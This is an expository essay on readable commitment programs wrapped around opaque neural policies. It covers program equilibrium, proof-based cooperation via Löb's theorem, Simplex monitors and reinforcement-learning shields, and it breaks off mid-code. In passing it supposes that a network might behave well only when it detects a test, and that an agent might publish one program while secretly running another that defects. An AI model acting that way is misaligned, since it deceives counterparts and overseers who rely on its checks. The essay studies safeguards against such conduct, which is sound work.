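# Transparent commitment programs around opaque learned policies

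## Why an opaque agent might commit through a small program

A commitment program, or wrapper, is a small readable program that makes an agent's strategic decisions and calls trained models only for defined subtasks. An agent built from neural networks has trouble showing another agent how it will behave, because nobody can tell this from its parameters. A page of ordinary code is much easier to show. If that code decides whether the agent cooperates, what it offers and when it walks away, the other agent, or counterpart, can inspect the code without having to understand the networks. The idea draws on game theory, where the study of players who gain by binding themselves in advance goes back to the 1950s, and on more recent work about AI systems that may bargain with one another.

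### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The standard example is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the counterpart's.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

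A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both cooperated.

A commitment is a step that visibly binds a player to a course of action, such as throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. An unconditional commitment to cooperate is useless here, since the other player would defect and take the 5. A conditional commitment could help. It binds a player to cooperate only with someone who has made a suitable commitment in return.

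The program game formalizes this, starting from a base game, here the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoff functions u₁ and u₂. Each player submits a program instead of an action. Program p₁ receives the text of p₂ and outputs an action for player 1, written p₁(p₂), and p₂ does the same for player 2. Player 1's payoff is then u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player gains by switching programs alone. Tennenholtz (2004) named the concept in *Program Equilibrium*. To keep the definition sound, he used a language without loops, so that every program halts, and assigned a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a malformed program.

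His solution to the dilemma is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

```
if counterpart_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Programs can read each other's text, so a program can cooperate if the other player's program is identical to it and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the switcher gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, with 1 each, so the program game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

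Tennenholtz then extended the construction to every finite game. The shared program lists an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. It can sustain any payoffs the players can reach by choosing their (possibly random) strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1.

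Under the exact-copy test, both programs defect if one file contains a single extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that rely on this test "very brittle". Nakayama widened the test so that a program also recognises similar programs, and later authors replaced the text comparison with a search for proofs or a simulation of the other program.

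### How game theorists reached conditional commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling started this line of work in 1956 and continued it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A player who hands the play to an agent with irreversible instructions changes what the other players expect, and therefore what they do. This works for threats as well as promises. Schelling also wrote about committing to a conditional choice, but Bastianello and Ismail (2021) observe in *Conditional strategy equilibrium* that he did not make entirely clear whether the players move in turn or at once. This matters a great deal because a player who moves second can respond to the first player's move, but when both move at once there is nothing yet to respond to.

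Nigel Howard took on that problem in 1971 with metagames. He wanted a player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to be able to adopt a rule such as "match the opponent". *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, explains that he dealt with the timing by building a hierarchy. At the lowest level a player picks an action, and at each level above it a player picks a response to the opponent's rules one level down. The hierarchy found few applications, and it grows fast. With two actions there are 4 ways to respond to an action, 16 ways to respond to those 4 rules, and 65,536 ways to respond to the 16.

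Without such a device, conditions on actions become circular. If one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to mismatching, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If both commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments, which don't determine which of the two occurs. The published version of the Kalai paper, *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so that no pair of prices can honour both advertisements.

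Programs avoid the circle because each responds to the other's text, which exists before either program runs. Several people found this independently. Preston McAfee described the exact-copy program in a 1984 technical report, and J. V. Howard (not the Howard of the metagames) described it again in 1988. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit J. V. Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

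Kalai and colleagues generalised the trick from programs to any "commitment device" that responds to the device the opponent has chosen, not to the action that device produces. In their example, each spouse in a divorce may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Each spouse may also go without a lawyer and play either cooperatively or aggressively. With the payoffs above, hiring a flexible lawyer does at least as well as any other option, whatever the other spouse chooses, so both hire one and both get 3. This works partly because each spouse has only four options. If players could submit any program, the best one would depend on what the other player submitted.

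Kalai and colleagues also closed a gap in the earlier theorem. In one example, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. A fair coin toss for the 10 would give each player 5 on average, but programs that randomise separately can reach an equal payoff of at most 3.125 each. Kalai and colleagues have each player's device carry a randomly chosen number, and the two numbers together decide the outcome, so neither player can bias the draw alone. This lets two players sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each at or above the floor. Each player can still choose not to commit and play the base game instead.

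### Why a neural network is a poor thing to submit

The exact-copy program fits on four lines, whereas a trained policy consists of millions of parameters, often far more. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that feeding one network's weights to another takes too much computation to be practical and has no well-defined meaning.

Comparing the files does not help much either, because many different files encode the same behaviour. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes a network's file but not the function it computes, so an exact-copy test would not match the two versions. The test could still recognise two identical copies of one network, but agents that different developers have trained on different data for different purposes will not be copies.

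Full disclosure can also hurt an agent by revealing its private information. For example, a purchasing agent's network may have learned the most its owner will pay. A seller that received the weights could find this limit by running the network on a range of offers and seeing where it stops accepting, even without understanding the weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, note that earlier work on mutually transparent programs had neglected the inefficiencies caused by this kind of private information.

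People disagree about how opaque learned agents will be to one another. Leskelä (2020), in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, expects that advanced systems produced by something like present training methods may remain about as hard for one another to read as human brains are. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life, which separately trained systems would lack. As a warning about raw complexity, Leskelä cites the nematode *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers have mapped but still mostly don't understand. A comment under the survey objects that the worm's map lacks the connection strengths, which a network's weight file would contain. Another suggests that agents instead run each other's networks in staged scenarios, such as a chance to betray, and watch what happens. This would provide real evidence without requiring agents to interpret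 the weights. But it would cover only the scenarios someone thought to stage, and a network that can tell a test from a real situation might behave well only in the test.

### Handing the strategic decisions to a readable program

Lin and colleagues avoid the difficulty by writing the whole policy as source code and having a language model interpret it. The wrapper is less drastic, since it keeps the networks as learned components and takes over only the strategic decisions. In a negotiation over a cargo, one network might estimate the cargo's value and another might parse the counterpart's messages, while the wrapper alone determines whether to accept an offer. The counterpart can then read a short text instead of a large array of numbers, and the agent can keep its weights private.

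Leskelä's survey sorts the mechanisms that advanced AI systems might use to make commitments believable, which lets us compare this approach with the alternatives. Leskelä finds a serious drawback in each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Where the credibility comes from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually transparent architectures | Agents inspect each other's code or goals directly | Trained systems may be too messy to inspect |
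| Centralised collaboration | Agents jointly build a far more capable arbitrator that checks their intentions | The arbitrator may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Decentralised collaboration | Agents vouch for each other along chains: A trusts B and B trusts C | The chains depend on trust that happens to exist already |
| Automated devices | A simple mechanism responds to events in a predictable way | Simple mechanisms cannot express most contracts |
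| Strategic delegation | A principal sends a delegate whose incentives favour keeping the commitment | The delegate may be as opaque as the principal |
| Iteration and punishment | Breaking a promise costs future business or brings a penalty | Agents may stay honest only while the stakes are low |

The closest things to a commitment program in Leskelä's survey are automated devices and strategic delegation, though the survey does not describe a readable program around neural networks. Its examples of automated devices include an army that mobilises troops it could not practically recall, and a Soviet control system that could presumably launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor input with minimal human involvement. These devices are convincing because they contain so little that a counterpart could misread. Delegation is more flexible. A company can appoint a manager to keep it in a market regardless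 of profits, so that a rival hoping to scare the company out will expect it to stay. But if the delegate is another large network with altered goals, the counterpart still has an opaque agent to interpret. A commitment program is meant to be a delegate that is as easy to read as an automated device.

Leskelä also looks for mechanisms that can express a wide range of contracts, do not depend on one particular architecture, and use few resources compared with what the agents stand to gain. In principle, a wrapper does well on all three criteria. Code can state complicated conditions, the same wrapper can sit on top of very different networks, and a short program takes almost no compute to run. In practice, these advantages depend on how much of the agent's conduct passes through the wrapper.

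The idea appears more directly in 2026 work from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with catastrophic conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* illustrates credible commitment with AIs that deploy subagents "bound to auditable instructions". It adds that such AIs could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other side has committed to the same strategy, which is what the exact-copy program does. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from June 2026, lists capabilities that AIs might develop. One is a kind of scaffolding, meaning ordinary software around a model, that separates an agent's first-order commitments from a conditional renegotiation wrapper. The first-order commitments fix what the agent demands, and the wrapper can replace a bad joint outcome with a better one if the counterpart's program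 would do the same. Both papers offer only one-line examples, not designs, and the bargaining model does not assume that agents can verify each other's source code.

In Tennenholtz's original theory, the players give their programs to a shared computer. It runs the same text that the other player's program reads, and the output counts as the player's move. He notes that the computer need not have the authority to carry out the moves it selects; the model assumes that somebody carries them out. An agent that publishes a wrapper and runs it on its own hardware does not assure its counterpart that the published text is what runs, or that the output will be carried out.

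Suppose an agent publishes the exact-copy program but secretly runs one that always defects. A counterpart that submits the matching text will cooperate and get 0, while the agent gets 5. Let q be the probability the counterpart assigns to the published program being the one that runs. Matching yields 3q on average and defecting yields 1 in either case, so the counterpart should match whenever q is above one third. But if faking carries no penalty, a self-interested agent will fake, because 5 beats 3, and a counterpart that understands this will put q close to zero. A counterpart that approves of the wrapper's code therefore still needs to know whether that code is running. It also needs to know whether the code settles what the agent does, since a learned component may still be able to send a message or take an action that the code does not govern.

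## The published program and the learned components it calls

Even if the published wrapper is the program that runs, which attestation tries to establish, the counterpart can read only part of the agent. The wrapper's text contains calls to trained models but not the models themselves, so what the counterpart can conclude from the text depends on how the wrapper uses the models' outputs.

### The wrapper as a function

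Besides the counterpart's program, a wrapper takes two further inputs, and we can write its action as

w(p, s, m(x))

Here p is the text of the counterpart's program, and s is the situation as the wrapper observes it directly, such as the size of an order. The wrapper passes an input x to the learned component m, which returns the answer m(x). A wrapper that calls several components receives an answer from each.

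Lin and colleagues distinguish a program's text from its execution logic, which is what the program does when it runs. In Tennenholtz's four-line program, the text determines the behaviour. A wrapper's text determines w but not m, so two agents can publish the same wrapper and act differently. This is partly an advantage, because agents with entirely different networks can pass an exact-copy test on their wrappers.

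### Four jobs for a learned component

A seller's wrapper might set prices with help from a model. The model could estimate a fact, such as the cost of delivery, which a written rule then turns into a price. Or it could rank options that the wrapper permits. For example, the wrapper might list prices of 80, 90 and 100 and charge whichever the model ranks first.

A model with more freedom could propose its own price, which the wrapper then checks. Nobody has to list the options in advance, but the check must work on anything the model might return, and the wrapper needs a fallback price for proposals that fail. The model could also supply the default policy, meaning what the seller would do without any commitment. The wrapper follows this policy in stated circumstances, such as when the buyer has published no program.

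The same network could do any of these jobs. Its accuracy affects the seller's profits in all of them, but the buyer's protection depends mainly on which job the wrapper gives it.

### The worst-case guarantee

To find out what the wrapper alone promises, fix its text and let the component be any function at all. Let Y be the set of everything the component could return. For a given counterpart program p and situation s, the actions still reachable are

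R(p, s) = { w(p, s, y) : y ∈ Y }

A promise defines a set G(p, s) of acceptable actions. The wrapper guarantees the promise in the worst case if R(p, s) is a subset of G(p, s) for every p and s the promise covers. A counterpart can check this without seeing the model's weights, and the guarantee still holds if the owner retrains the model or someone replaces it with a hostile one.

Y has to include malformed answers and the case where no answer arrives, so the wrapper needs a time limit. If the wrapper randomises, R contains every action it might draw. In a repeated interaction, R has to contain whole sequences of actions, since an early action can change later situations.

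A simple pricing rule passes this test:

```
price = min(100, model.price(order))
```

This charges the lower of 100 and the model's price. R contains every price up to 100 and none above it, so the buyer has a cap whatever the model returns. A faulty model could still sell the goods for 1, so a careful seller would add a minimum. In Python, `min(100, x)` returns 100 when x is the special value "not a number", but `min(x, 100)` returns x, so the cap holds for every output only if 100 is the first argument. The cap also limits only the value the code uses as the price, not, for example, a handling fee that the model adds elsewhere.

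Now compare a rule that charges at most 100 if the model judges the buyer honest:

```
if model.judges_honest(buyer):
    price = min(100, model.price(order))
else:
    price = model.price(order)
```

If the model always answers "no", every buyer reaches the last line, so R contains every price. The rule promises the cap only to buyers whom the seller's own model labels honest. If that model labels an honest buyer correctly with probability h, the cap protects the buyer with probability at least h. But h depends on the network, which the buyer cannot read, and the seller may benefit from a low h. The seller could repair the rule by capping the last line at 120. The wrapper would then guarantee a price of at most 120 for every model, and the model would determine only whether the buyer also gets the cap of 100. Alternatively, the seller could replace the judgement of honesty with a test that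 the buyer can run on its own program.

The same analysis works for each of the four jobs.

| Job of the component | Example rule | Actions still reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fact | Charge the estimated delivery cost plus 10% | Any price |
| Ranking permitted options | Charge whichever of 80, 90 and 100 the model puts first | 80, 90 or 100 |
| Proposing an action | Charge the model's price if it is at most 100, otherwise 100 | Any price up to 100 |
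| Supplying the default policy | Cooperate with an exact copy, otherwise let the model choose | Cooperation with an exact copy; either action with anyone else |

Of the model outputs in this table, an estimate gives the buyer the least protection, even though it looks the most harmless. A rule that passes an estimate straight through to the price does not constrain the price.

The last row also shows that a guarantee about actions may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose, with the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, that a counterpart submits a program that always defects. If the agent's model cooperates with probability c, the counterpart gets 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c on average, compared with 3 for submitting an exact copy. The counterpart therefore does better by defecting whenever c is above one half. Tennenholtz's program avoids this because it always defects against a program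 that differs from it. A wrapper that leaves this branch to a model still guarantees that exact copies cooperate, but counterparts may have no reason to submit one.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have used simple programs to contain complex ones for decades. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs a machine until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the traditional design treats the complex controller as a black box and leaves the simple one in charge for good after a switch. The version in that paper can switch back to the complex controller, a neural network, and retrain it.

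Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems around neural networks. In one, a network with 769 parameters proposes motor commands to balance a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor computes an instability index from the angles and angular speeds of the arm and pendulum. The index is 0 at perfect balance. The engineers calculated that the simple controller could still recover the pendulum while the index is below 1, so the network may keep control in that range. When the index reaches 1, the simple controller takes over until the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, the monitor switched to the simple controller, and that controller stabilised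 it.

The monitor does not use the network's internals, as a worst-case guarantee requires. But it checks the current state, not the state that the network's next command will produce, so a bad enough command could make the pendulum unrecoverable in a single step. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee needs a one-step prediction, which they left out because time and computing resources were limited. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also sampled the boundary of the safe region while varying the physical parameters by 5%, and found no states from which the simple controller could not recover the pendulum. They note that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

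Their other system is a wheeled rover in a corridor, and its rules are closer to the price cap. As the rover nears an obstacle, the safety program limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stops it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. To simulate an attack, they doubled the network's output. The rover still finished the course, with the safety program cutting its speed near the walls.

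The rover's side protection is weaker. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor about two metres wide. They justify this partly by noting that the network's output never exceeds 1 metre per second. That limit comes from the learned component, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover did not crash, but the side protection is not guaranteed to work with every possible component.

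The original design also needs a fallback that has been verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking safety while the system runs, so even the fallback can be a neural network. The original requirement is much easier to meet for a commitment program than for a pendulum, because the fallback can be a fixed price or a refusal to trade, and anyone can verify either by reading one line. But a refusal is no use to a buyer who wants a promise of supply, so the fallback has to be an action that the counterpart would accept.

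Simplex is still in use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it when a system with learned parts cannot yet be completely verified.

### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. A shield is a program that removes actions that break a formal rule, such as "never enter the lava". In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute a risk for every action in every state: the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. A pre-shield gives the learner only the actions whose risk is below a chosen limit, and the learner picks one. A post-shield lets the learner propose any action and substitutes another if the proposal is too risky. The pre-shield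 corresponds to having the learned component rank permitted options, and the post-shield to having it propose an action that the wrapper may override.

Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields in two small grid worlds, averaging over five training runs for each setting. In one world, the agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on certain tiles near lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agent reached high rewards early in training and broke the safety rule only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, an opponent tried to catch the agent, and the risk limit was zero. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to escape effectively.

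Risk can accumulate over a run even when the risk of each action is limited. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that if every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, the probability of disaster within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ at 1% and 100 steps, this bound is about 63%. The proof assumes that the agent starts in a safe state and never reaches a state where every action exceeds the risk limit. In such a state, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky action, even though it exceeds the limit.

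*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that does not depend on the agent's policy. It calls a shield strongly safe if every policy becomes safe once the shield has modified it, which is the same as the worst-case guarantee. The paper proves that when the rule allows some probability of failure, no strongly safe shield can leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

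A simplified version of their example shows why. A coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and an action that always causes failure, and the agreed limit on failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room, whether left or right, meets the limit. But a shield that permits both of these policies would also permit one that takes the bad action in both rooms and always fails, because the shield's decision depends only on the room the agent has entered. A wrapper meant to limit defection to 5% of cases would have the same problem, but one that enforces "never charge more than 100" would not, because it can check each price on its own.

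*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by requiring the policy to specify, before each random event, how it divides its remaining allowance of risk among the possible outcomes. In the example, the policy would have to specify before the coin toss in which room it would take the risk.

They focus mainly on environments whose probabilities are unknown. They estimated these probabilities from between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action, in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. One kind of shield treated the best estimates as exact. The robust shields instead used ranges that contained all the true probabilities with 95% confidence, and were designed for the worst case within those ranges. Across three random seeds, the robust shields met the required safety level, while the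 shields built on best estimates often missed it at small and moderate sample sizes. However, agents with robust shields earned less reward when data were scarce, and with too few samples it was sometimes impossible to build a robust shield. The researchers measured safety over only 15 evaluation episodes, which is few for checking a small probability of failure, so their proof is stronger evidence of safety than these measurements.

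Each of these guarantees holds only if certain assumptions about sensing and the environment are true.

| System | Assumption about sensing | Assumption about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Nesti and colleagues) | Sensors report both angles correctly | The equations of motion are close to the real machine |
| Rover (Nesti and colleagues) | The laser scanner detects obstacles ahead and to the sides | The rover brakes as it did in the trials |
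| Grid worlds (Pranger and Könighofer) | The shield knows the exact state | The slip probabilities and the opponent's possible moves are correct |
| Robust shields (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | The shield knows the safety-relevant state | The true probabilities lie within the estimated ranges |
| Shields for imperfect perception (Scarbro and colleagues) | A set of estimates contains the true state with a chosen probability | The transition probabilities are known |

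Scarbro and colleagues consider agents that sense through a neural network, such as an aircraft that finds its position on a taxiway from camera images. The network returns a set of possible positions instead of one, and the shield permits an action only if it would be allowed at every position in the set. The network is therefore estimating facts, and its estimates can be wrong. The probabilistic guarantee holds for new images that resemble the calibration images, but the agent's actions change which images it sees. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) notes that this can invalidate the guarantee unless the designers correct for it.

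Scale is another limit. The test environments in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) range from 81 states to about 100,000, and Pranger and Könighofer say that their tool works only for small state spaces because it handles each state individually. A price cap needs no model of the environment, because the program itself sets the price. But if a promise refers to the outside world, such as "charge at most 100 and deliver the goods undamaged", the wrapper has the same sensing and prediction problems as the rover.

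*Governable Individuals* (2026) comes closest to using this machinery for commitments. It describes a thin layer that intercepts every action a neural policy proposes and classifies it by what it would read, write, change or spend. The layer admits the action only if its effect falls within a committed boundary. The commitment can stay the same while the network keeps learning because it does not depend on the weights. It still relies on correct classification, since a misclassified action could pass.

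### The case for making the whole agent simple

An agent could avoid these problems by doing without learned components. If the agent is short and fully readable, a counterpart can work out exactly what it will do in each situation, rather than only a range of possible actions. The counterpart wouldn't have to rely on a judgement of honesty or the calibration of a sensor network. But simple rules often make worse decisions, which can leave both sides worse off.

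*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses this trade-off with a model of delegation. An agent, such as a lender, builds a function that predicts whether applicants will repay. A principal, such as a regulator, has somewhat different preferences and can set constraints. The function may be too complex for the principal to take in, so the principal sees only a short description, which gives the coefficients from a linear regression of the predictions on a few chosen variables. The principal can either require a function simple enough to describe completely, or allow a complex one and put requirements on the description.

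If the principal allows a complex function, the agent follows the principal's instructions for the described part and chooses the rest itself. In one example, a company oversees a hiring manager's scoring system but sees only how the scores depend on whether a candidate has a college degree. The company controls the weight on degrees, while the manager chooses the weight on gaps in the CV.

Which policy is better for the principal depends on what is easier to describe. Let D(g) be the average squared error left over after the best short description of a function g. Write f_A for the predictions that the agent would like to make and f_P for those that the principal would like. When the two sides want different predictions for the same population, the complex function with a constrained description is better for the principal if and only if

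D(f_A − f_P) < D(f_P)

A complex function is worth allowing when the disagreement between the two sides is easier to describe than the principal's ideal function. Requiring a fully simple function can be better when the disagreement is large and complicated, or when a simple function would be nearly as good. The description should also focus on the disagreement. Blattner and colleagues call such a description a targeted explainer, in contrast to an agnostic explainer, which summarises the function's overall behaviour as well as possible.

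They tested the theory on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. The simulated regulator wanted smaller score differences between minority and non-minority applicants. Each description used five variables. The table shows the prediction error and how many percentage points higher the approval rate was for non-minority applicants than for minority applicants.

| Lending model | Approval gap | Mean squared error |
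|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

With the targeted explainer, the complex model had a smaller approval gap than either simple model and also predicted repayment better. The benefit to both sides is less clear in Blattner and colleagues' other test, where the regulator cared about losses in a bad economy. The targeted constraint again served the regulator better than a simple model. But if we weight the good and bad economies 80 to 20, as they do for the lender, the lender's average error under that constraint is about 0.131, compared with 0.123 for the simple model it would have chosen itself. The lender still does better than with the simple model the regulator would have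 chosen.

The theorem assumes that prediction quality is measured by squared error, that descriptions are linear, and that the principal knows the data distribution and receives an accurate description. The constraint applies to average behaviour, so a lender could satisfy the constraints on all five coefficients and still treat one applicant very badly, whereas a price cap protects each buyer on each sale. The result therefore supports constraining a complex agent instead of replacing it, but a constrained description is a weaker safeguard than a worst-case guarantee.

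The condition also helps explain why the two pricing rules have such different results. If the buyer's only worry is paying more than 100, one line of code describes the whole disagreement, and the seller can use as complex a model as it likes to choose a price within that limit. Under the rule about honest buyers, the disagreement is about whom the model will classify as honest. No short description of the wrapper can settle that, so the buyer has good reason to insist on a simple test.

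## How one commitment program reads another

A wrapper that cooperates only with suitable counterparts needs a way to test the counterpart's program. It can compare the program's text with its own, search for a proof of what the program will do, run the program, or ask a trained model to judge it. Sometimes it sees only a summary, such as a score for how similar the two programs are. The methods differ most when the counterpart calls a neural network, and two short wrappers help to show why:

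```
# Veto wrapper
if passes_test(counterpart_program) and not model.sees_emergency():
    cooperate
else:
    defect

# Default-policy wrapper
if passes_test(counterpart_program):
    cooperate
else:
    model.choose_action()
```

The default-policy wrapper guarantees cooperation with a counterpart that passes the test, even in the worst case, because the model acts only when the counterpart has failed. The veto wrapper does not guarantee this, because the model can cancel cooperation after the counterpart has passed.

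### Comparing the texts

When programs call networks, the exact-copy test is brittle and also needs a rule for whether the weights count as part of the text.

Suppose a commitment program compares only the wrappers. Two agents publish the veto wrapper, and one of them supplies a model that always reports an emergency. The wrapper texts match, so the other agent cooperates and gets 0, while the agent with the rigged model defects and gets 5. This trick fails with the default-policy wrapper, which calls no model once the texts match.

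If the test also compares the weights, for example through a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file changes), both agents have to run the same network, and the match ends as soon as one of them retrains it. Comparing weights still does not fix the veto wrapper, because an owner can feed the shared network a false alarm. A sensible rule is to compare the weights only of models that can change the promised action, and to give those models only inputs that both sides can check.

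### Proving what the counterpart will do

A program can avoid depending on the exact text by looking for a proof about the counterpart's behaviour. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
for text in all_texts_up_to(k):
    if is_proof(text, "the counterpart cooperates with this program"):
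        return cooperate
return defect
```

The program checks whether each text of up to k characters is a valid proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, which can express facts about programs as facts about numbers. Even a proof that an always-defecting program defects takes more than 10 characters, so the search would miss it with k = 10 but find it with k = 1 billion.

If the formal system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a counterpart that defects. Its counterpart therefore gets a payoff of at most 3, by cooperating in a way that DUPOC can verify. If two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium.

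The two copies cooperate for every sufficiently large k, though this is not obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which looks like an endless regress. When Critch and his coauthors surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true", it can also prove C. Let C be the statement that both copies cooperate. The condition holds because, if C has a short enough proof, each copy will find it and cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

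1. Arithmetic can code sentences as numbers, which lets us write a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if Ψ has a proof, then C is true".
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of C.
3. If C has a proof, both copies find it and cooperate, so C is true. Together with step 2, this means that if Ψ has a proof, C is true. But that is exactly what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ.
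4. Since Ψ has a proof, it follows from Ψ that C is true. The whole argument is now a proof of C.

Unlike the original theorem, Critch's version accounts for the length of proofs and shows that, for k above some threshold, the proof fits within k characters.

The same argument shows that two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection and so seems more generous than DUPOC. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD, which Critch and his coauthors had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, so the two programs must take opposite actions in a formal system that treats those actions symmetrically. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

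Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies proofs mechanically. They also found an error in the earlier paper's analysis of a program that defects if its own cooperation would imply the counterpart's defection. The earlier paper said this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough k, the program defects against everyone.

#### Proofs about programs that call networks

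In principle, a prover who has a network's weights and exact input could prove what the network returns by writing out the whole calculation, but for a large network the proof would be enormous. Cooper and colleagues note that proving things about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. In practice, then, a prover has to rely on the wrapper's worst-case guarantees.

The default-policy wrapper can pass such a test. If its own test is a proof search, Löb's argument works for two copies with entirely different models, since each cooperates once it finds the proof. But it loses DUPOC's protection against exploitation, because its model might cooperate with a defector after the search fails. The veto wrapper cannot use Löb's argument, because its model might report an emergency even if a proof of cooperation existed, so the condition of Löb's theorem fails. DUPOC would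 defect against it even if the model never used its veto. Critch and colleagues describe this as a way of rewarding legible cooperation, since counterparts made of "spaghetti code" aren't rewarded for cooperating in ways that nobody can verify.

A proof about probabilities helps only a little. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its counterpart cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For q of at least one half and large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. This suits a wrapper that randomizes its own choices, but a network that cooperated in 95% of tests does not qualify because test results don't prove how likely it is to cooperate.

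Searching for a proof by trying texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the order does not affect the theorem, so two programs that try the standard proof of mutual cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. A neural network could suggest which proofs to try. As long as the wrapper eventually checks every text up to the limit, a bad network can only slow it down. But if the wrapper tries only the network's suggestions, it may miss a proof that exists, and whether the condition of Löb's theorem holds again depends on the network.

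Proof search can fail for reasons unrelated to networks. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its counterpart is CUPOD and cooperates unless it finds one. When the program meets DUPOC, this search fails, so it cooperates. But DUPOC must prove within its own limit that the other program's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough. Of the 78 pairings among their twelve programs, 9 depend on open questions of this kind. A designer can reduce the risk by making a program cooperate when a search succeeds instead of when it fails.

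### Running the counterpart's program

A program can also find out what its counterpart will do by running it. If two programs simply ran each other, neither would ever finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by sometimes cooperating without looking:

```
if random_number() < ε:
    cooperate
else:
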